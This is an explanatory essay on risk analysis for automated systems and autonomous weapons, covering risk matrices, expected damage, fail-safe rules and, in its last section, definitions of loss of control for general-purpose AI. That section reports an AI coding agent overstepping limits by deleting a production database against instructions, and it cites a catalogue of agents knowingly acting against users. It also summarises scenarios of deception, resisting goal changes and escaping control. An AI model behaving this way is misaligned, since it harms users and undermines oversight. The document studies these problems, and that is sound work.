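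Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was greatest when the automation moved from presenting information to choosing or carrying out actions. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off when they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control room simulator. They suspected that results from simpler laboratory tasks might not apply to trained professionals doing complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. It therefore remains uncertain how much automation weakens experts' ability to cope with its failures, but the Patriot crews were also professionals, and their training had taught them to trust the system.

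Better automation can also make the whole system safer while making its supervisor less effective. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, so that one failure gets through every 10,000 tasks. If engineers improve the machine so that it fails once in 100,000 tasks, and the supervisor becomes so inattentive that they catch only 30% of the failures, one gets through about every 143,000 tasks. Estimates of the new machine's risk should therefore not assume the old 90% catch rate, but the conundrum is a poor reason to keep a machine unreliable.

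Supervisors can be useful if they have a definite job and enough time to do it. The US C-RAM system defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. It automatically marks no-fire areas around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms that each target is a real rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The machine tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, but the person may catch something its programmers did not foresee. With very little time, a person can make things worse. Scharre notes that people who improve a chess computer's play in slow games don't help when they have only 30 to 60 seconds to play, and may introduce errors.

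### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, gives engineers a formal way to judge whether people can avert harm in time. The standard, first published in 2011 and updated with a second edition in 2018, calls this ability controllability.

Engineers start with a malfunction, such as power steering that suddenly pulls to one side, and a driving situation, such as a bend on a country road. They then grade three things. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in that situation. The highest grade can apply to situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0, for situations that are controllable in general, to C3:

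- C1, simply controllable: at least 99% of drivers or other people involved can avoid the harm.
- C2, normally controllable: between 90% and 99% can avoid it.
- C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable: fewer than 90% can avoid it.

Together the grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. The table gives the levels for malfunctions of the highest severity, S3.

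| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |

If almost every driver could hold the car straight when the steering pulled in a common situation, the steering would need level B. If one driver in 20 could not, it would need level C, and if one in five could not, level D. Higher levels require engineers to do more work to prevent the malfunction.

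The grades are partly judgements. Engineers can test controllability with real drivers, but the rule for failure-free tests applies to drivers as it does to weapons. If 20 drivers all cope with a malfunction, engineers can be 95% confident only that at least about 85% of drivers would. To claim 90% with the same confidence, they would need 29 drivers who all cope, and to claim 99% they would need 299. The standard accepts that a test for C1 may need too many people to be practical, so engineers often have to use expert judgement. The takeover experiments suggest caution, because an expert who pictures an alert driver with both hands on the wheel may grade a car too generously if its driver is reading emails.

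In a car without a driver, nobody inside can correct a malfunction. The standard allows engineers to count the reactions of pedestrians and other drivers, who may get out of the way, but a pedestrian who does not see the car coming cannot react. Engineers would therefore usually have to assume C3. If a dangerous steering fault in a common situation needed only level B with a capable driver, it would need level D without one.

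A driverless car also has to make itself safe after a failure, which used to be the driver's job. Under rules that Arizona issued in 2018, which NTSB quotes, the car should reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by coming to a complete stop. Stopping is a good response in a quiet street but may be a bad one in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash. The software misclassified a pedestrian because of its design. A companion standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't capable enough. Scharre's definition of failure includes both malfunctions and design shortfalls, because nobody at Uber intended the car to hit the pedestrian.

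### When communications fail

Operators who lose contact with a machine cannot notice or correct its mistakes. Until the link returns or the mission ends, the machine follows the rules people gave it beforehand. Scharre describes three possible sets of rules for uncrewed armed vehicles.

| Rule after losing contact | Attack targets that people approved earlier | Use lethal force in self-defence | Attack new targets |
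|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, if limited and proportional | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "fail-safe" vehicle may still destroy something after losing contact. Like a cruise missile, it continues to a target that a person chose, and it can defend itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. If its commanders learn that the target is a school, they cannot call it off. Scharre uses "fail-safe" differently when he discusses supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, where it means that the weapon stops engaging targets altogether. A commander who hears that a drone is fail-safe should ask whether it will continue to its target or stop engaging targets.

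The fail-dangerous rule protects an expensive vehicle from an enemy who jams its radio and then tries to shoot it down. Scharre thinks this limited self-defence might be justified. But the vehicle has to recognise an attack correctly, and a friendly pilot could fire at it by mistake, as an F-16 pilot did at a Patriot battery in 2003. If the vehicle returned fire, one mistaken shot could grow into a fight between allies, and no one would have a link to the vehicle to stop it.

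A fail-deadly vehicle switches from supervised to fully autonomous operation when it loses contact. An enemy can cause this by jamming the radio, including when the vehicle is near civilians or friendly troops. An assessment based on supervised operation would then greatly underestimate the possible damage.

Scharre considers cutting the link to keep hackers out a bad tradeoff. Malware can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and without a link the operators cannot take back control. Cutting the link might lower the probability of an intrusion, but it would raise the damage an intruder could do.

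An army can often avoid the choice by keeping a person nearby. Jamming that blocks a satellite link may not block a short-range, jam-resistant one. Scharre suggests that people in crewed vehicles further back could approve targets for uncrewed vehicles at the front. Each decision would require little data, since the weapon could guide itself once a person approved its target.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive lists "communications degradation" among the possible causes of failure. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended to break off or request further input. If the link is down, the weapon cannot request input, so it must break off. But a fail-deadly weapon that could finish its attacks within the permitted time and area would not have to break off, so the directive does not forbid such a weapon, though it would generally require senior officials to review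 it.

### "Before unacceptable levels of damage occur"

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets a standard for correction time but doesn't specify a number of seconds.

Whether a weapon meets this definition depends on its speed and targets as well as its operator. Suppose a ship's gun begins to engage false targets, firing at a new one every four seconds, and its operator needs ten seconds to stop it, so it engages three. The damage is probably acceptable if the targets are flocks of birds, but if they are airliners, even the first shot is unacceptable, and an operator who waits to see a wrong shot will act too late.

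The operator could still prevent that first shot if the gun showed its intended target early enough. A 12-second warning before each shot would leave time for the ten-second correction, with two seconds to spare. But a fast missile might hit the ship during those 12 seconds. To shorten the warning, the crew would have to accept more wrong shots or find a faster way to correct the gun.

Two of the directive's design rules could help with that. Weapons must give operators clear feedback about their status, which helps people notice a failure. The controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take, a distinction the operator in the F/A-18 shootdown apparently missed or forgot.

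Operator-supervised weapons that are exempt from senior review include those that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which give a supervisor the least time to think. But a weapon too fast for its supervisor to stop in time would not meet the directive's definition of operator-supervised, so it should not qualify for the exemption.

Physical access also affects how quickly people can stop a weapon. Scharre noted in 2016 that the supervised weapons then in use were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles. Their operators had wired connections and could disable a weapon by hand if its software stopped responding. A remote supervisor depends on software, and the same attack that makes a weapon fire at friendly forces might also lock its supervisor out. The 2023 exemptions include networked defences located away from the base they protect, and weapons that defend drones and other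 uncrewed craft, so the nearest person able to disable some of these weapons by hand may be many miles away.

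## Combining probability and consequence

Scharre describes risk as the probability and consequences of a loss of control, but gives no rule for combining them. A commander choosing between a weapon that often hits empty ground and one that very rarely hits a bus needs some way to compare the two.

### Expected damage

The usual rule is to multiply. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online textbook, gives it as the probability of an undesired event times its consequences. If several different events could occur, an analyst adds up the products:

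*E* = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + …

The result, *E*, is the expected damage, or the average over many repetitions.

Suppose a small drone has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a crash costing $50,000, and a large drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash costing $5 million. The expected damage from each is $500 a year. An air force with 10,000 of each would lose an average of $5 million a year on each type, though its losses on the small drones would vary less from year to year. A farmer with one uninsured drone could probably absorb a $50,000 loss but not a $5 million one.

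Expected damage is a good guide when the same gamble recurs many times, the losses add up, and no single loss is large enough to ruin whoever bears it. It also requires measuring all damage in the same unit, and deaths and dollars have no common unit.

The probability of failure has to cover the whole period of use. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on friendly forces in each encounter would do so hundreds of times in a campaign with millions of encounters.

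### Scenarios and curves

The two drones have the same expected damage but present different risks. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reject the phrase "probability times consequence" for this reason and prefer "probability and consequence". They define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets.

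For a patrol drone, a very short list might look like this.

| Scenario | Probability per mission | Damage | Chance of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile hits empty ground | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1.11% |
| A missile hits a friendly truck | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.11% |
| A missile hits a bus | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

The scenarios must not overlap, or the analyst will count some accidents twice. The last column is a running total of the probabilities, added from the bottom row upwards. Plotted against damage, it gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. One end of the curve shows the chance of any damage at all, and the other shows the greatest damage possible.

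The expected damage is 0.03, and each scenario contributes a third of it. Someone who knew only that total could not tell whether the drone was likely to waste missiles or to kill a busload of people.

Risk curves can also be extended to kinds of damage that have no common unit. Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk surface, with one kind of damage along each axis and the probability as the height. An army could put deaths on one axis and financial losses on the other, without having to assign a monetary value to a life.

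### A thousand weapons

Expected damage is most misleading when many machines can fail together. Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous weapons, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of one wrong engagement during a campaign. In one version of the fleet, the weapons fail independently. In the other, they all share a flaw, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something triggers it in every weapon.

The expected number of wrong engagements is one in both cases (1,000 × 0.001 = 1 and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1), but the chances of reaching each level of damage are very different.

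| Wrong engagements | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 0.1% |
| At least 5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| At least 10 | About 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The fleet with independent failures will probably have an accident, but almost certainly not a disaster. Commanders of the fleet with the shared flaw will probably see no accidents, and they may take this as proof of safety. Scharre is referring to this second kind of fleet when he warns that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control and still be capable of mass fratricide.

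The two risk curves cross between five and six wrong engagements. Kaplan and Garrick point out that when curves cross, nobody can simply say that one risk is bigger. The comparison depends on how much worse a large accident is than several small ones. If an army could replace each loss and carry on, it might reasonably be indifferent between the fleets. If the harm instead grew with the square of the number of wrong engagements, because allies left the war or a crisis escalated, the expected harm would be about 2 for the independent fleet and 1,000 for the other.

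Most real fleets would fall in between. If a tenth of each weapon's chance of failure came from a shared flaw, the expected number of wrong engagements would still be about one, and the chance of losing control of the whole fleet would be 1 in 10,000. The army could also give half its weapons a separately written program. If each program had its own 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a large accident would be twice as likely, but it would involve 500 weapons instead of 1,000. Both halves would fail together only once in a million campaigns, if the programmers had not made the same mistake.

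### When failure and slow correction have the same cause

An analyst who estimates probability and consequence separately can get even the expected damage badly wrong. Suppose an enemy jams a weapon's radio link on 10% of its missions. Jamming deprives the weapon of data it needs to identify targets, which makes failure more likely, and it also makes the failure slower to correct. Each minute of failure does one unit of damage.

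| | Share of missions | Chance of failure | Correction time | Contribution to expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 90% | 0.001 | 1 minute | 0.0009 |
| Jamming | 10% | 0.05 | 60 minutes | 0.3 |
| All missions | 100% | 0.0059 on average | 6.9 minutes on average | 0.301 |

The expected damage is 0.301 units per mission. Multiplying the two averages in the bottom row gives 0.041, less than a seventh of the true figure.

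The mistake lies in the 6.9 minutes. That is the average over all missions, most of which have no jamming and no failure to correct. About 85% of the failures happen during jamming, so the average correction time when the weapon actually fails is 51 minutes. The correct rule is

expected damage = probability of failure × average damage *given failure*

and 0.0059 × 51 is 0.301.

Scharre's definitions help here because they refer to the probability of failure in a particular environment and the damage possible "in that environment". An analyst who assesses each environment separately, as in the table, will not mix the jammed missions with the others. Kaplan and Garrick's list has the same advantage because each scenario keeps its own probability and damage.

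This kind of dependence is common. A mass missile attack gives a weapon's software unusual inputs and leaves its crew little time to check them. Knight Capital's faulty program generated the kind of heavy trading that made the staff's monitoring screen lag. Dependence can also work in the other direction. If a self-driving car makes most of its mistakes while parking at walking pace, multiplying its average failure rate by its average potential damage overstates its risk.

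The calculation also shows where to spend money. Eliminating every failure on missions without jamming would reduce the expected damage only from 0.301 to 0.300. Halving the failure rate during jamming would reduce it to 0.151. Making the weapon cease fire within a minute of starting to fail, even when its link is down, would reduce it to 0.006 without preventing any failures. A simple way to do this is to make the weapon cease fire whenever it loses the link, but the enemy could then stop it from firing by jamming the link.

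### Uncertain probabilities and unlisted scenarios

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared flaw would usually be a degree of belief about one fleet, which either has the flaw or does not. It would rarely come from counting how many fleets have such a flaw.

Kaplan and Garrick suggest drawing a family of curves to show how uncertain such probabilities are. An engineer might be 50% confident that accidents of a given size happen less than once in 1,000 campaigns, and 90% confident that they happen less than once in 100. For a single decision about expected damage, the average over the family is enough. The spread is useful when the army can still run more tests, because a wide spread means more testing might change the army's decision.

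No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents, worried about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding one more scenario, "other", and estimating its probability as for any rare event, taking into account that nothing of the kind has happened yet. They also point out that an incomplete list does not count against reactors in particular, because a list for any alternative would be incomplete too.

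Years without an unlisted accident help to limit the probability of one, but not the damage it could do, and the "other" row needs a figure for both. The weapon's physical limits provide the figure for damage. In a scenario nobody imagined, a missile that flies for four minutes can do much less damage than a drone that carries six missiles for a day.

### The Pentagon's risk matrix

Engineers often lack the data to draw a curve, so they use a table instead. A risk matrix divides severity and probability into a few levels each and gives every combination a rating. ISO 26262, the car standard, uses a similar table. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires system safety consistent with the department's 2012 standard, *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E).

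The standard has four categories of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million, marginal if it could cause an injury that makes someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and negligible below that. The standard also grades environmental damage. Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable", with a further level for eliminated hazards. The ranges in this table are examples from the standard's appendix.

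| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

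The rating determines who may accept the risk. Under the acquisition rules that the standard cites, a programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but a high one needs the approval of the service's top acquisition official. This is a sensible use for a matrix, because an organisation needs some way to decide which problems its senior people should see.

The matrix does not separate the two fleets of 1,000 weapons. If each wrong engagement kills somebody, the severity is catastrophic in both cases, because one death and a thousand deaths fall in the same column. A 1 in 1,000 chance counts as occasional, so each independent weapon is rated high risk, and so is the fleet with the shared flaw.

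Analysts also have to choose one severity for a hazard with several possible outcomes. Yellman (2000), in *The Three Facets of Risk*, warns that using the greatest possible loss can make the conclusions much too optimistic or too pessimistic. For the patrol drone, the worst outcome is hitting a bus, with a damage of 100. Multiplying that damage by the 1.11% chance of any wrong hit gives 1.11, which is 37 times the true expected damage. Multiplying it by the probability of hitting a bus gives 0.01, which is only a third of the expected damage.

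The current standard is based on the 2012 edition. The Air Force published an amendment, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), on 27 September 2023 as part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega report in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that by October 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it as MIL-STD-882F or adopt a standard from outside the government.

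### Software without a probability

For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces the probability of failure with the degree of control the software has. The table lists the standard's five categories of software control, each with the closest kind of human control in Scharre's scheme.

| Category in the standard | What the software does | Closest kind of control in Scharre's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone to step in before an accident | Fully autonomous |
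| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but leaves time for a separate safeguard or a person to step in | Supervised |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that need something or someone else to complete them | Semi-autonomous |
| Influential | Supplies information that people use in decisions, but that they need not act on to avoid an accident | None |
| No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

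The Pentagon's safety standard and its directive on weapons therefore define "semi-autonomous" differently. An engineer and a policy official could both call the same gun semi-autonomous but disagree about whether it needs permission to fire.

According to a summary from NDIA, a US defence industry association, engineers start with a hazard, find the software's control category, and combine this with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index. The index determines the "level of rigor", meaning how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. For a catastrophic hazard, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both get an index of 1, which requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code as well as in-depth safety testing. Software whose commands someone else must complete gets a 2, which doesn't require code analysis. If engineers don't finish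 the work required for an index of 1, the standard classes the software's contribution to risk as high.

In Scharre's terms, the scheme considers only consequence. Severity corresponds roughly to inherent hazard, and the control category reflects whether anyone can correct a failure in time. Probability enters indirectly, through the reasonable assumption that more thorough work makes failures less likely, but nobody can convert a completed list of tasks into a failure rate. The scheme also depends on safeguards working in practice. If operators approve whatever the machine recommends, as the Patriot crews tended to, software that formally needs their approval may get less scrutiny than it should.

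### Why matrices can rank risks wrongly

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox measured risk as probability times consequence and proved that risk matrices can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

In the simplest risk matrix, probability and severity each range from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. The rating is low if both are below the line, medium if only one is above it, and high if both are.

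| | Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| Risk B | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

The matrix rates B above A, although A is more than twice as large. The same error occurs among all risks whose probability and severity add up to 0.75. Those rated low all have a product above 0.125, and those rated medium all have a product of 0.125 or less. Whenever the matrix rates one of these risks above another, it gets the order wrong, so tossing a coin would be more accurate.

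Finer divisions reduce such errors but cannot remove them. Suppose two neighbouring cells with different ratings share an edge at a probability of 0.5, where severity runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Close to that edge, a risk in the higher-rated cell with a severity near 0.2 has a product of about 0.1, while a risk in the lower-rated cell with a severity near 0.8 has a product of about 0.4. Such errors occur wherever two ratings meet, because cells have straight edges and lines of equal risk are curved. Cox concluded that a matrix should at least keep its top and bottom ratings apart, so that the errors affect only neighbouring ratings.

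The Pentagon's matrix passes this test. With the appendix's example probabilities and losses measured in money, every high risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000, and every low one has at most about $1,000. But a medium risk can have a far smaller expected loss than a low one. A 9 in 1,000 chance of losing $90,000 is rated low, with an expected loss of $810, while a 1 in 10 million chance of losing $200,000 is rated medium, with an expected loss of two cents.

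A defender of the matrix could object that expected loss is the wrong standard, since people have good reasons to dread a disaster more than its average loss suggests. That would justify giving extra weight to the possible loss of a whole fleet, but not to the two cents.

If a matrix's ratings never fall as probability or severity rises, such mistakes occur only when the more severe of two risks is the less likely one. An army has to make this kind of comparison between semi-autonomous weapons, which fail one shot at a time, and autonomous weapons, which might on rare occasions all fail together.

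Blanchard and colleagues propose a matrix for autonomous weapons but acknowledge that it is only a starting point. They mention replacing its levels with continuous scales, which avoid sudden jumps between ratings, or using categories with blurred boundaries. They also adopt a proposal by the risk researcher Terje Aven to allow for weak evidence. If a weapon is thought unlikely to hit the wrong target but little is known about it, they would treat it like a better-understood hazard in the next higher likelihood band.

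The probability bands in the example matrix are 20 percentage points wide, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major disaster falls in the same band as a 1 in 6 chance, and both are rated "low". Bands that each cover a factor of ten, like most of the Pentagon's, are much better for rare failures. A practical approach is to use a matrix to sort a long list of hazards and then calculate the expected damage, and if possible the risk curve, for any that are severe or close to a boundary.

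### Acceptable risk

A risk curve does not show whether anyone should accept the risk. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition identifies who decides but includes no guidance on how to decide.

The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also refers to "acceptable levels", but it gives a little more guidance. Senior reviewers must check that the standard of testing suits the possible consequences, so a weapon that could do more damage needs stronger evidence that it works. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when there is likely to be the most pressure to accept a risk and the least time to measure it.

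Kaplan and Garrick consider "what risk is acceptable?" the wrong question. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a sensible person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if a safer option offers the same benefits at little extra cost. The acceptable risk is that of the best available option, so it can change when a new option appears.

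Scharre similarly asks militaries to weigh the risk of using an autonomous weapon against the risk of not using it. Suppose 20 rockets are heading for a base, and each would kill one person on average. Guns that need human approval to fire stop 12 of them and cause an average of 0.01 friendly deaths by mistake. Guns that fire on their own under human supervision stop 19 and cause 0.3. The supervised guns cause 30 times as many expected deaths by mistake, but total expected deaths fall from about 8 to 1.3.

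The balance changes if people have enough time to approve each shot. Scharre doubts the value of autonomous weapons that target people, because attackers on foot move so slowly that waiting for approval puts a defender at little disadvantage. He also finds the case for fully autonomous attacks unclear, since a person nearby could often approve the targets. Because he expects some failures over a long enough period of use, he concludes that the military need for an autonomous weapon would have to be "quite high" to justify using it.

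Countries will judge that need differently. A state that fears for its survival may reasonably take risks that a secure one would not, and Scharre notes that some states take risks deliberately to intimidate others. Each state's choice also affects its neighbours, who had no say in it.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with what society would lose without it. He recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting technologies such as genetic engineering, and keeping but improving systems such as air travel and chemical plants. Scharre takes this as a precedent for asking whether to forgo certain autonomous weapons.

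Such a judgement depends heavily on the alternatives, as Perrow's case against nuclear power shows. Burning coal kills many people every year through air pollution, even when nothing goes wrong. A country that closed its reactors and burned more coal might exchange a small chance of catastrophe for a large and certain harm. With autonomous weapons, the alternative is often a similar weapon that requires human approval, so giving up the autonomous version may sacrifice much less.

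Another approach is to keep a very dangerous weapon and rely on strict procedures to make accidents rare. Nuclear weapons are the best test of this approach. No country has used one in war since 1945, even by accident, but Scharre describes some worrying lapses. In 1980 a faulty computer chip led American commanders to tell the national security adviser that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. In 2007 a B-52 crew flew across the United States without knowing that six nuclear weapons were on board. Scharre fears that armies would take less care with autonomous weapons, because each one seems precise and much less destructive than a nuclear weapon.

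### Risks that fall on other people

Comparing total harm with total benefit ignores who bears the harm and who gets the benefit. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected to adding up everyone's risks and benefits, because a large enough gain for some people could then justify almost any risk to others. He started from everyone's right not to be put at risk by others. But an absolute right would forbid driving, so he allowed an exception when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

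Ordinary traffic roughly fits this exception. Most people endanger others when they drive and accept danger from other drivers, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. A person who has to live beside a chemical plant that benefits customers far away has a much stronger complaint.

Koopman and Widen (2024) apply similar objections to driverless cars in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They agree that the cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers in comparable conditions, but do not think this is enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, driverless cars halve deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who thought people might reject a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall.

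They therefore want manufacturers to avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups, and to count careless driving as a failure whatever the overall record. In court, decades of safe driving do not excuse a driver for running a red light. They argue that saving 1,000 lives does not entitle anyone to commit one homicide. They note that American regulators already work this way to some extent, usually ordering recalls over particular dangerous behaviours instead of judging a car's total crash rate.

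A strong argument against an absolute ban on transferring risk is that rejecting Goodall's car would let 1,000 occupants die to protect 100 pedestrians. The occupants' lives count too, even if nobody can name them in advance. The argument is weaker if the manufacturer could protect the pedestrians at a reasonable cost, and a company that can point to 900 lives saved has less reason to try.

Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which one improvement hides the harm from another change. A driverless car with automatic emergency braking may crash less often than the average car, even though its self-driving software makes it more dangerous than the same car with a human driver. An army could make the same mistake by comparing a new autonomous drone with an old crewed aircraft. If the drone hit fewer wrong targets because it had better sensors, the army might credit autonomy instead.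 A fair comparison would be with the same drone when it needs human approval to strike.

The problem of distribution is worse for weapons. Suppose an autonomous weapon would save 100 of an army's own soldiers over a campaign but kill 20 more civilians, for a net saving of 80 lives. The civilians are not part of any fair exchange of risks with the army, and they gain nothing unless it is fighting on their behalf. Blanchard and colleagues note that, according to one tradition in the ethics of war, soldiers should accept more danger to spare civilians. On that view, the army should probably refuse the weapon, and it might even prefer one that led to more deaths in total but fewer among civilians.

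They propose weighing the harm a weapon does to a principle, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, against its military benefit, and multiplying each side by the importance of what is at stake. They decline to supply numbers because there are no agreed values and any they chose could seem arbitrary. Instead, they propose that a forum of governments, armed forces, humanitarian organisations and civilians decide how much risk is tolerable. They admit that it is hard to define the community such a forum should represent. For example, people who will live near a future battlefield may not yet know that they belong to it.

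## Loss of control in general-purpose AI systems

People need to agree on what "loss of control" of AI means before they can decide how much risk of it is tolerable. General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, perform thousands of tasks for millions of people. Writers use the phrase for anything from an assistant ignoring one instruction to human extinction.

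Scharre counts any departure from the operator's intent as a failure, however brief or harmless. Newer definitions differ on whether loss of control requires such a departure, whether the harm must be catastrophic, and whether people must be unable to regain control.

### Definitions in law and policy

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The rest of the passage, quoted by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, lists possible sources of these risks, such as deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The Code defines loss of control as the loss of an ability, so a model that nobody could shut down would meet the definition even if it had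 done everything its users wanted. The wording doesn't mention harm, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must be capable of significantly affecting the EU market.

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, sets a stricter test for loss of control. Its 2025 edition describes scenarios in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining control". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) counts the 2026 edition among the works that use "loss of control" to mean a permanent loss of human oversight. A loss of control can meet the 2025 test without being permanent. The operators at Three Mile Island had no clear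 path to regaining control for more than two hours before they found one.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control of a model, if it results in death or bodily injury, but the law does not define "loss of control". The threshold for "catastrophic risk" is much higher, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One way a model could contribute to such an incident is by evading the control of its developer or user.

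The definition in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 comes closest to Scharre's. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, including acting against the instructions of "designers or operators" and pursuing goals they did not intend. The last item is behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". If that phrase applies only to the last item, a chatbot that writes six lines when its user asked for five meets the definition. If it applies to the whole list, very few incidents so far would meet the definition. The last item begins with "otherwise", which somewhat supports the second reading.

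| Definition | Departure from intent | Catastrophic harm | No way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre's 2016 report | Required | Not required | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Not required | Not in the definition, but the Code calls it a systemic risk | Not required |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Not mentioned | Not required | Required, in the sense that no path is clear |
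| SB 53 | Not mentioned | One death or injury is enough for a reportable incident | Not required |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Required by most items on its list | Harm to humanity, on one reading | Not required |

Stix and colleagues describe an AI coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. This was a failure by Scharre's definition and a loss of control under the broad reading of the bill. It arguably also fits the literal wording of the EU Code, since the user could not reliably direct the agent. It does not fit the Safety Report's definition, because the user easily regained control. A Californian developer would not have to report it as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt.

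### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to reconcile these uses by dividing events according to their outcomes. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction.

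A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for their economic cost to be estimated. Four ended in human extinction. The others were two pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of AI manipulating people.

They plotted the 12 by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both scores came from the estimated cost in dollars:

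score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A score of 100 stands for $550 trillion, and a score of 50 for about $23 million. The threshold between a deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, or a score of 62, which is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the nation. All 12 scenarios were above this threshold, and the least costly was $30 billion. Eight counted as bounded loss of control and four as strict.

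Most failures in Scharre's sense would be deviations. If an AI trading agent lost $460 million, as Knight Capital's software did in 2012, the incident would score 59. By cost alone, the crash in Tempe in which Uber's test car killed a pedestrian would also be far below the threshold. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed 44 cases of AI agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. Stix and colleagues found no real event that reached the level of their scenarios.

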